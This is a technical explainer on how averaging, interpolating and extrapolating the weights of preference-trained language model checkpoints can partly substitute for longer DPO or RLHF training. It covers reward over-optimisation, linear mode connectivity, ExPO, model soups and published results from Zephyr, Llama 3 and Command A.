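# Averaging, interpolating and extrapolating the weights of aligned language models instead of training them longer on preferences

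## Preference training, its length, and the arithmetic of checkpoints

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of that list saved at one point in training. Two checkpoints of the same architecture hold their numbers in the same order, so anyone who has both can average them or subtract one from the other, position by position, without any training data. Researchers have used this arithmetic as a partial substitute for preference training, the stage that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. Model soups and rewarded soups average separately trained models, WARM averages reward models, WARP averages during and between reinforcement-learning runs, and ExPO extrapolates beyond a partly trained checkpoint. How much training these methods can replace depends on what the extra training would have done.

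### From pre-training to preferences

In pre-training, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on prompts paired with good example answers, which produces the SFT checkpoint, θ0, where preference training starts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a current sequence for its reasoning models: SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The models improved at every stage, and reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than straight after SFT.

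The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer samples pairs of answers from the SFT model, people pick the better one of each pair, and a reward model r(x, y) learns to score answer y to prompt x so that the scores predict the picks. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer y1 to y2 with probability σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy π, the model that writes the answers, to maximise

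average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ πref)

The KL divergence in the second term compares π with the reference model πref, which is normally the SFT model. It is the log of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under πref, averaged over answers that π produces. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes π for moving away from πref.

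Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for penalizing a policy that moves away from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, add that the penalty limits the loss of abilities from pre-training, known as the alignment tax. They also note that a policy that must stay near its starting point cannot collect as much reward.

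DPO reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has a known best solution, in which π(y|x) is proportional to πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

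−log σ( β log[π(yw|x)/πref(yw|x)] − β log[π(yl|x)/πref(yl|x)] )

Here yw is the preferred answer and yl the rejected one. Training raises the probability of yw relative to yl, and β has the same role as before.

### What "longer" can mean

A small public run shows the different senses of "more training". Hugging Face trained zephyr-7b-dpo for one epoch, or one pass through the data, on about 61,000 preference pairs. At 128 pairs per step, this took 478 steps. Within that epoch, each additional step used new data. A second epoch would have added steps but no new data. A larger learning rate would have moved the weights further at each step, with the same number of steps and the same data.

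A "longer" run can be a weak or a strong baseline, depending on which training setting the experimenter changes. In *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (the ExPO paper), Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the Zephyr recipe with a fifth of the steps and got an average reward-model score of 4.37 on held-out prompts. Two epochs over the same data gave 4.93, but three gave only 4.47. Raising the learning rate from 5e-7 to 2e-6 gave 5.33, about the same as training for 40% of the steps at the original rate (5.30).

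Preference runs are already short. *WildTrace* (2026) gives these settings for Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters: two epochs of SFT at a learning rate of 8e-5, one epoch of DPO at 1e-6, and then 450 steps of reinforcement learning at 1e-6.

A checkpoint is undertrained if more training by the same recipe would improve it. In the Zephyr setting, the average reward on a set of test instructions was 3.42 for the SFT model, 4.70 after 20% of the steps, 5.77 after 40% and 6.16 at the end, so by that measure the 20% checkpoint was undertrained. The fraction of steps completed is not enough alone to show whether a checkpoint is undertrained, because a run can also go on too long.

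Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for RLHF. Human labels cost too much for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and policies then trained against the proxies. KL from the starting policy grew throughout training. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL, and a and b for fitted constants, they found that the gold score followed

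R(d) = d(a − b log d)

The gold score peaks where its derivative is zero, at log d = a/b − 1. Past that point, the policy exploits the proxy's errors, which is reward hacking. In that set-up, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but models trained with it also improve and then get worse. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO and two related methods to train models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. With a weak KL constraint, the models were at their best a quarter of the way through their single epoch and then got worse. The Zephyr checkpoint at 20% of its run, by contrast, had most of its improvement still to come.

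More preference data moves the peak outwards, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, and find that this form fits experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model well. The useful KL budget therefore grows with log M, so multiplying the data by ten increases it by only a roughly constant amount.

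A developer also can't tell from the training curve when to stop. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between DPO's loss and the quality of the answers. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that stopping at the lowest evaluation loss picks a suboptimal checkpoint, since higher loss went with better win rates. Choosing a checkpoint therefore requires generating answers and judging them. Preference training can also add unwanted traits along with the wanted ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after the DPO stage, and that later reinforcement learning did not remove it.

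### One formula

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined the task vector as the fine-tuned weights minus the weights from which fine-tuning began. Adding a task vector back at full strength recovers the fine-tuned model. Adding it at some other strength, or together with others, gives a new model. With several fine-tuned models θ1, θ2 and so on, all from the same θ0, the general form is

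θ = θ0 + Σ λi(θi − θ0)

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes merged models in the same way and lets each λi be any real number. All five methods use this expression or a close variant. In WARM, the θi are reward models instead of policies, and one stage of WARP replaces the straight line with an arc.

Take a model with only two weights. It starts at θ0 = (1.0, 2.0), and two training runs end at θ1 = (1.4, 2.2) and θ2 = (1.2, 2.6). The task vectors are (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6).

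| λ1 | λ2 | Operation | Resulting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | plain average of θ1 and θ2 | (1.3, 2.4) |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | weighted average, nearer θ1 | (1.35, 2.3) |
| 0.5 | 0 | interpolation between θ0 and θ1 | (1.2, 2.1) |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | average, then halfway back to θ0 | (1.15, 2.2) |
| 1.5 | 0 | extrapolation past θ1, with α = 0.5 | (1.6, 2.3) |

When the coefficients sum to one, θ0 drops out of the formula and the result is an ordinary average of the trained models. A sum below one pulls the result back towards the SFT checkpoint, and a sum above one moves it further from that checkpoint than training did. For a single trained model, extrapolating with strength α means setting λ1 = 1 + α, which gives θ1 + α(θ1 − θ0). Coefficients can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the 2019 model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from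 the original model, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

The formula can produce a good or a bad model, depending largely on how far training has moved the weights. Running the merged model takes no more compute than running any one of the models it combines, but choosing the λi takes extra compute because it means trying candidate values on held-out prompts.

### What a substitute could save

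The most obvious saving from checkpoint arithmetic is in training steps. Zheng and colleagues report that the full Zephyr run takes about 12 GPU-hours and a run one fifth as long takes about 2.5. If arithmetic on the shorter run's checkpoint reached the same quality, the developer would save about 9.5 GPU-hours, minus the compute needed to find α.

A developer has to fix β before training without knowing the best value, so finding it can take many runs. The 2024 study of over-optimisation in DPO and its relatives covered seven values of β, three loss functions and three model sizes, a total of 63 combinations. Conflicting preferences, such as for thorough answers and for short ones, also add runs, because each compromise would normally need its own. Mixing finished checkpoints can supply the intermediate models without these extra runs, though producing the checkpoints can itself require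 more training. WARP lets a user trade high reward against low KL by adjusting a single coefficient, but Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that it takes a lot of compute to train, because each iteration needs several reinforcement-learning runs.

Once a policy has exploited its reward model, more training steps make things worse. To repair the policy, the developer has to collect new comparisons, fit a new reward model and run the reinforcement learning again from an earlier checkpoint. A reward model that is harder to exploit, or a policy pulled back towards θ0, might postpone this retraining. The value of the delay is hard to express in GPU-hours because it depends on how often the developer would otherwise have had to start over.

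### How to read the scores

The easiest measure to compute is the average score that a reward model gives to answers on held-out prompts. Only differences between scores are meaningful, because adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so a 6 from one reward model cannot be compared with a 6 from another. The average also makes a model look better than it is whenever the same reward model guided the training or chose the λi.

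In AlpacaEval 2.0, as described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 fixed instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The raw win rate is the average of those probabilities. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction, but its score fell to 22.9% when the researchers told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

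The length-controlled (LC) win rate corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the two answers' difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. It then sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions. The correction narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers, whose win rates became 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation across models with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

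Length-controlled (LC) win rates only partly correct for length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved a single model's LC win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the requested length. That six-point range is large compared with the gain from the whole Zephyr DPO run, which raised the LC win rate from 8.7% at the SFT checkpoint to 17.3% at the final step. A gain of two or three points that comes with longer answers is therefore somewhat suspect.

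MT-Bench is smaller, with 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*). In the version relevant here, GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Grading answers singly is less precise than comparing them in pairs, because it can miss subtle differences between two models and the scores may drift when the judge model changes. Differences of under a tenth of a point on 80 questions are weak evidence.

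A plot with KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical shows how far each policy moved from the SFT model to reach its reward. The best policies lie at the top left. A training run traces a curve that starts at the SFT model, where KL is zero, and moves right. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy beats on one axis without losing on the other. A method improves the front if it gets more reward at the same KL.

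Two findings by Gao and colleagues limit what such a plot can show. First, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably improving the gold score, so a better-looking front may reflect only more exploitation of the reward model. Second, picking the best of n sampled answers uses far less KL than reinforcement learning does, so they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. The same caution should apply when comparing a merged model with a trained one at the same KL, because weight arithmetic is another optimisation method.

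## Why straight lines between checkpoints can stand in for training

It is not obvious that averaging two networks' weights should produce a working network, since a model's output depends on products of weights across dozens of layers. When the two networks were trained from different random starts, the average is often useless, partly because they can store similar units in different orders. Suppose that one network's first hidden unit responds to questions and its second to code, and that another network computes the same function with the two units swapped. In their average, each unit responds half to questions and half to code, so later layers receive the same signal for either.

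### Linear mode connectivity

The usual test measures the loss along the straight line between two trained models. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the average loss of the two endpoints. When the barrier is close to zero, the models have linear mode connectivity, where a "mode" is a region of low loss that training has found. Jonathan Frankle and colleagues coined the term in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), according to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023). Their main finding, according to *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022), was that large image networks end up in the same linearly connected mode if they share their first epochs of training and then train separately.

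*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that linear connectivity is common when two models share an early part of their training, or when the units of one have been reordered to match those of the other. Otherwise, the loss is often much higher at the midpoint between the models. Low-loss paths between them can still exist, but they are curved, so they don't help a developer who wants to average the two checkpoints.

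Language models of similar size can have very different barriers. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports a low barrier for Pythia models, even at 6.9 billion parameters, and a much higher one for OLMo-7B. The paper suggests training data, initialisation and the course of optimisation as possible reasons.

Preference-trained models meet the first condition because they all start from the same θ0. That model has already been through pre-training and SFT, so the units probably keep their roles during preference training. This makes a low barrier likely, though not certain. A low barrier means only that the models along the line are not much worse than the endpoints. It doesn't show whether an average beats both endpoints, or whether extrapolating past one of them is worthwhile.

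### How far preference training moves the weights

Zheng and colleagues compared the pre-trained, SFT and DPO checkpoints of zephyr-7b-dpo. The Frobenius norm of the difference between two checkpoints is the ordinary distance between them, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their weights. The normalised version uses the mean of the squares instead of the sum, which gives a typical change per weight.

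| From | To | Frobenius norm | Normalised norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | SFT | 0.9882 | 1.955 × 10⁻⁴ |
| SFT | DPO | 0.0357 | 6.348 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pre-trained | DPO | 0.9889 | 1.965 × 10⁻⁴ |

By the first measure, DPO moved the weights about 1/28 as far as SFT had. Zheng and colleagues computed the norms separately for each parameter tensor (roughly, each weight matrix) and do not explain how they combined them. The ratio of the two norms implies about 25 to 32 million entries, so the figures seem to describe a typical matrix rather than the distance across all seven billion weights.

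The third row also roughly indicates the direction of the DPO update. The total distance would have been about 1.02 if DPO had continued in the direction of SFT, and about 0.95 if it had reversed part of SFT. The measured 0.9889 is close to what Pythagoras' theorem gives for two moves at right angles. Unrelated directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the DPO task vector looks like a new direction rather than a continuation of SFT.

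The KL penalty, a low learning rate and a run of only a few hundred steps all help explain the short distance. Yet that distance of 0.0357 was enough to roughly double the model's LC win rate. Checkpoint arithmetic depends on how much the slope of quality changes along the way.

### The first-order argument

Write ω(θ) for the quality of the model with weights θ. Nobody can write ω down as a formula, so Zheng and colleagues use the average score from a reward model in its place. If Δθ = θ1 − θ0 is small enough, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

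ω(θ0 + γΔθ) ≈ ω(θ0) + γ ∇ω(θ0) · Δθ

Setting γ = 1 shows that ∇ω(θ0) · Δθ is approximately ω(θ1) − ω(θ0), which is positive if training helped. Setting γ = 1 + α then gives

ω(θ1 + αΔθ) ≈ ω(θ1) + α[ω(θ1) − ω(θ0)]

Under this approximation, moving 50% farther along the line gives 50% more improvement. The formula predicts a gain from any α for which the approximation still holds. It has no maximum, so a developer cannot use it to choose α.

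Zheng and colleagues tested the expansion between the endpoints on several open models trained with DPO or RLHF. They interpolated between each model's SFT checkpoint and its trained version, with γ between 0 and 1, and used two open reward models to score the answers to UltraFeedback development prompts. The interpolated models wrote fluent text. Their scores generally lay between those of the SFT checkpoint and the trained model, and rose with γ.

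This result supports interpolation, but it is a weak test of extrapolation. For example, the curve 2γ − γ² rises from γ = 0 to γ = 1, where its slope is zero, and then falls. A run that stopped at the best point on its line would produce a curve like this. Extrapolation helps only if quality is still rising at θ1, which means that the slope at the end of the run, ∇ω(θ1) · Δθ, must be positive. The Taylor argument uses the slope at the start instead.

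### A toy model of shortfall and noise

A quadratic makes the difference concrete. The model in this part is the author's own illustration and does not come from any of the papers. Let quality fall with the squared distance from an optimum θ*, and let training head straight for θ* but stop after covering a fraction a of the way:

θ1 = θ0 + a(θ* − θ0)

Extrapolating with strength α covers a fraction (1 + α)a. The remaining loss of quality is proportional to [1 − (1 + α)a]², which is zero at

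α = (1 − a)/a

At twice this value, the model overshoots the optimum by as much as θ1 fell short of it, so the two are equally good. Any larger α makes the model worse than θ1.

| Fraction covered, a | Share of possible gain already made | Share of the run's own gain present at its midpoint | Best α | Worse than θ1 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 53% | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 58% | 1 | 2 |
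| 0.8 | 96% | 67% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0 |

Interpolated scores rise with γ in every row, including the last, where extrapolation can only do harm. The midpoint scores could be more informative. If the model halfway along the line already has three quarters of the gain, extrapolation has nothing to add, but if it has about half, extrapolation may still add a lot. In practice, benchmark noise would often hide the difference between 53% and 58%, so trying a few values of α is safer. The best values of α that Zheng and colleagues found also fell as training went on, from 8.0 after a tenth of the steps to 0.3 after all of them.

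Real training makes quick progress in directions where quality is sensitive to the weights and slow progress elsewhere, so it doesn't follow a straight line to the optimum. Suppose the optimum is equally far from the starting point in two directions, one with ten times the curvature of the other, and a run has covered the full distance in the steep direction but only a fifth of it in the shallow one. Extrapolating with α = 4 would reach the optimum in the shallow direction, but any α above zero overshoots in the steep one, and the best compromise is only about 0.016. A single α for all the weights therefore works well only if the run has made similar progress in the directions that matter.

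Random error changes the picture again. Training runs from the same θ0 end in different places because they see the data in a different order or sample different answers. Add to each run's endpoint an independent error with mean zero and variance σ², measured as an expected squared distance. Averaging M runs leaves the shortfall as it was and divides the variance by M. Extrapolating one run can remove the shortfall, but it multiplies the variance by (1 + α)². With a = 0.5, a starting distance of 1 and σ² = 0.05, the expected squared distances from the optimum are:

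| Operation | From shortfall | From noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| one run | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| average of five runs | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| one run, α = 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| average of five runs, then α = 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Averaging removes independent error, and extrapolation removes a shortfall that all the runs share. Noise also lowers the best α. In this example, the best α is 1 without noise, about 0.67 for a single noisy run, and about 0.92 after averaging five runs. If the runs have already reached the optimum on average, it is best to step back slightly towards θ0, because shrinking the task vector also shrinks its error.

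Runs trained on the same preference data make some of the same errors. If each run's error has variance σ² and any two runs' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ², however many runs are averaged. Averaging does not reduce a mistake that all the runs share, such as a bias toward long answers that comes from the data, and extrapolation multiplies it by 1 + α.

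### The same operation on output probabilities

Preference training has a best point for each strength β of the KL penalty, whereas the toy model assumes only one. A short derivation shows how to move between these points.

Recall from DPO that the best policy π at strength β is proportional to πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Dividing β by a number λ multiplies the exponent by λ. Since exp(r/β) is proportional to π/πref for a given prompt, the best policy at strength β/λ is proportional to

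πref · (π/πref)^λ = πref^(1−λ) · π^λ

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives this and builds a sampling method on it. Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model and λ = 1 the trained policy. A value between 0 and 1 imitates a stronger penalty, and λ = 2 imitates a penalty half as strong. If the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 50% and the trained policy gives them 80% and 20%, then λ = 0.5 gives about 67% and 33%, and λ = 2 gives about 94% and 6%.

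The exact mixture requires a sum over every possible answer, which no one can compute. Liu and colleagues therefore apply it one token at a time. A model produces a logit, or raw score, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Because logits are log-probabilities up to a constant, the token-level mixture is

softmax[(1 − λ)h_ref + λh]

where h_ref and h are the two models' logits. This has the same form as the weight formula for a single trained model, with λ = 1 + α. It needs both models in memory and takes about twice as long to generate an answer.

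Liu and colleagues tested the mixtures by retraining models at the penalties the mixtures were supposed to imitate. In the main experiment, they trained T5-Large, a small model by today's standards, to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1. They then tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10, and PaLM 2 compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ above 1, and both worked better with a penalty weaker than 0.1.

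Mixtures matched retrained models less closely on another measure: how often a model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. The gap widened as λ increased, and Liu and colleagues say that the approximation fails in the extrapolation region. A mixture can thus win about as often as a retrained model without having the same probabilities. On other tasks, the text lost coherence at values of λ such as 5 or 10.

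In a sweep from λ = 0 to λ = 2, Zephyr's MT-Bench score was almost at its best at λ = 1, so going further offered little gain. The sweep also suggested that λ = 0.5 would lower the score only slightly. Liu and colleagues retrained the model at the corresponding strength, β = 0.2, and got 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 30.0%, compared with 12.7% for the original and 36.5% for the SFT checkpoint. In this case, mixing the weights took little compute and identified one retraining run worth doing, which avoided a search over β.

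Later work tried to make this idea more practical. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) uses λ to interpolate and extrapolate the strength of alignment at inference. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to match the mixed probabilities, which avoids doubling the computation for decoding but again requires some training.

Imitating a weaker penalty is useful only if the original penalty was too strong. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) varied β for two 7-billion-parameter models and found that weakening the penalty generally raised AlpacaEval 2.0 scores until the penalty became too weak. That agrees with the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured as KL grew.

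The theorem also assumes that the checkpoint is the optimum for the reward in question, which a partly trained checkpoint is not. The algebra still works in a limited sense, because any policy π is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, β log(π/πref). Setting λ above 1 therefore gives the optimal policy for that same implicit reward under a weaker penalty. This strengthens whatever preferences the run has learned so far, including mistaken ones, but does not add those it would have learned from the remaining data.

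### From outputs back to weights

Running a model with averaged or extrapolated weights takes less compute than mixing logits, because only one model has to run. The KL result carries over only if the logits are nearly linear in the weights along the line, for every prompt and partial answer that matters. The model at θ0 + λΔθ then has logits close to h_ref + λ(h − h_ref), which is the same mixture as before.

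A little curvature causes much larger errors outside the two checkpoints than between them. If a logit follows h_ref + bλ + ½cλ² along the line, where c is the curvature, then mixing weights and mixing logits give results that differ by ½c(λ² − λ). The size of this difference is c/8 at the midpoint, c at λ = 2 and about 4.4c at λ = 3.5 (α = 2.5). An error too small to notice in an interpolation test at the midpoint can therefore be 35 times larger at α = 2.5.

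Direct evidence comparing weight mixing with logit mixing is limited. Liu and colleagues also combined the weights of the Zephyr checkpoints and found that this worked, but less well than combining logits. *BUMP* (2026) measured how far the predictions of different mixtures were from those of an equal logit mixture in ResNet-20 image classifiers, and weight mixtures remained substantially further away than other logit mixtures. Small image networks are a poor guide to a 7-billion-parameter model after a short DPO run, but the result shows that mixing weights is not always equivalent to mixing logits.

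Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, asked when a fine-tuned network behaves like a linear one. They added a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights and proved a bound on the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearised version. The bound grows with training time and with how quickly the network's gradient can change. It assumes a squared loss, and the experiments use LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. Preference training penalises changes in output probabilities rather than distance from the starting weights, so the bound does not apply to it directly. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also note that linearisation failed in some earlier fine-tuning experiments.

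Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of whether models change linearly over training, in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value across saved checkpoints, and another to the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of answers. Across twelve settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the lines explained a median of 73% to 87% of the variance in the weights and 73% to 84% of the variance in the log-probabilities.

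Together, these two findings are what one would expect if the outputs were nearly linear in the weights. Wang and colleagues also looked inside a layer. If its weights and input both change linearly with time t, its output contains a term in t², which they found was very small compared with the linear terms.

A high R², the share of variance that a straight line explains, does not prove that a trend will continue. A line fitted to the curve 2γ − γ² between 0 and 1 has an R² of about 0.94, even though the curve is flat by the end. When Wang and colleagues extrapolated the weights, performance on competition mathematics first rose and then fell as they went further.

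It is unclear how far this applies to DPO or RLHF. Wang and colleagues attribute the linearity to noisy rewards, which make individual updates mostly cancel out and leave a steady drift in one direction. Their supervised comparison run had a median R² of only 0.43 for weights and 0.34 for log-probabilities. Adding artificial noise to supervised training raised the figure for weights to as much as 0.58. The comparison is imperfect because the supervised run used a learning rate of 1e-3, while most of the reinforcement-learning runs used 1e-6. If this explanation is right, DPO might behave more like the supervised run, since it learns from fixed pairs of answers. Wang and colleagues did not test DPO, and they leave open whether RLHF with a learned reward model shows the same pattern.

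A trend may continue past a checkpoint without overall quality improving. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) interpolated between the weights of code models trained by reinforcement learning and extrapolated beyond both endpoints. In one direction, the programs continued to hit time or memory limits less often and give wrong results more often, as they had between the endpoints. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat over a broad range, then fell at extreme coefficients as more answers ran out of tokens.

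## Averaging separately trained policies: model soups and rewarded soups

Developers usually fine-tune a model several times with different learning rates, data orders and numbers of epochs, then keep the checkpoint with the best held-out score and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) proposed averaging the weights of the better checkpoints instead. They worked mostly with image classifiers trained on ordinary labels, but developers now use much the same methods on language models, including after preference training.

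### Uniform and greedy soups

A uniform soup is the plain average of all the fine-tuned models, which must share their starting weights. One bad model can spoil it, so Wortsman and colleagues mainly use a greedy soup, which tests every ingredient before keeping it:

1. Score each model on held-out data and sort the models from best to worst.
2. Put the best model in the soup.
3. Average the next model's weights with those of the models already in the soup, and score the result on the same held-out data.
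4. Keep the new model if the score has not fallen. Otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 down the list.

Suppose three models score 80, 79 and 70 on held-out data. Averaging the weights of the first two gives a model that scores 80.5, so the second stays in the soup. Adding the third lowers the score to 78, so it is left out. The finished soup cannot score worse than the best single model on the held-out data, but it may on new data.

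In the main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet classification with randomly chosen hyperparameters. They held back about 2% of the training images to choose which models to average, and the greedy soup included five of the 72. The table also gives results for ensembles, which run every member on each image and average the logits.

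| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The shifted sets show the same kinds of objects in other forms, such as sketches. The greedy soup gained 0.65 points on ImageNet and almost three on the shifted sets. The uniform soup, which includes the bad models, scored below the best single model on ImageNet but had the highest score in the table on the shifted sets. A developer who tunes only for ImageNet would therefore miss some of the benefit of averaging.

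Gains were smaller with a stronger starting model. The greedy soup averaged 14 of 58 fine-tuned copies of ViT-G, a much larger image model, and reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet. The copy with the best held-out score reached 90.72%, and the highest test accuracy of any single copy was 90.78%.

The early evidence on language was thin, and Wortsman and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. They fine-tuned two older models, BERT and T5, on four text-classification tasks, with 32 runs for each pairing of model and task. In seven of the eight pairings, the greedy soup matched or beat the best single run, by at most 0.8 points. The published figures for the eighth, T5 on a grammar task, are inconsistent.

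A soup of this kind saves no training by itself, because its ingredients come from a search that the developer has already run. However, a side experiment by Wortsman and colleagues suggests a way to train fewer models. They varied a single hyperparameter, such as the learning rate, over a grid and averaged only the two models from the ends of the grid. In most cases, this average beat the best individual model in the grid. A developer could then train two models instead of the whole grid, at the risk that their average might not beat the grid's best model.

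### How close a soup comes to an ensemble

An ensemble of k models takes k times as long to run, while a soup takes as long as one model. Their outputs match when the logits are linear in the weights, and Wortsman and colleagues derived an approximation for how far apart their losses are when the logits are only nearly linear. For two models mixed in proportions 1 − λ and λ, and leaving out a calibration factor, it is

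L(soup) − L(ensemble) ≈ ½λ(1 − λ) · [V − L″]

L″ is the second derivative of the soup's loss along the line between the models. It is positive if the loss curves upwards like a bowl, and this favours the soup. V is the variance of the difference between the two models' logits over classes drawn from the soup's predicted probabilities, averaged over inputs. V is never negative, so it always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the two models nearly agree or if the soup gives nearly all its probability to one class.

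Across many pairs of models, this estimate closely tracked the real difference in loss once Wortsman and colleagues left out the runs with the highest learning rate, 1e-4. Those runs had moved far from the starting weights, sometimes past a loss barrier, and the greedy procedure often rejected them. Preference-trained policies have an advantage here because they move so little. But a language model often has many reasonable next tokens and is less certain than an image classifier, so V probably stays small only if the policies largely agree.

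Policies that agree completely gain nothing from averaging, however. The accuracy gained by averaging two CLIP models rose as the angle between their task vectors approached 90 degrees. Changing the learning rate, the seed or the data augmentation could produce pairs closer to perpendicular. The best models to average are thus close enough to avoid a barrier but different enough to make different mistakes.

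Combining the outputs of 20 models in an ensemble improved calibration (the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy), but averaging their weights into a soup did not have the same effect.

### Averaging in released language models

Several developers of large language models now routinely average checkpoints, but they publish far less evidence for the practice than researchers working on image models do. Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), says Meta averaged models at the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages. The section that describes this doesn't compare the averaged models with unaveraged checkpoints, so it doesn't show whether averaging helped.

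In the same report, Meta's developers also found that DPO on short texts alone did not damage performance on long ones, provided that the SFT model already handled long texts well. They suspect this is because DPO took fewer steps than SFT. That fits the short distances measured in the Zephyr run, which make it likely that two DPO checkpoints can be averaged without harm.

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its enterprise model, describes building a multilingual expert by training several models with the same configuration but different random seeds, then uniformly averaging their weights. Averaging helped slightly after SFT but did not help after preference tuning. The report gives no figures for either finding.

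The report doesn't explain this result either, but the earlier toy model suggests two possible explanations. Averaging removes only the error that differs between runs. Preference runs with different seeds may end so close together that averaging has little to remove, or most of their error may come from their shared preference data. Averaging runs with different data or hyperparameters might work better. The Command A result is therefore stronger evidence against averaging preference runs that differ only in seed than against averaging in general.

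Cohere also averaged checkpoints while training its code expert. At both supervised stages, it merged the models from the best few seeds, typically two or three in the first stage. *Command A* reports that the merged model was always a better starting point for further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was also more stable and gave better results from a merged checkpoint than from an individual one. Cohere then merged the final policy with its parent checkpoint, in the style of WARP.

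| Model and stage | Practice | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, reward model, SFT and DPO | average of several models | none stated |
| Command A, multilingual SFT | uniform average over seeds | slight gain, no figure |
| Command A, multilingual preference tuning | uniform average over seeds | no gain |
| Command A, code SFT | average of the best few seeds | better start for later training, no figure |
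| Command A, code reinforcement learning | start from a merged checkpoint | more stable and better results, no figure |

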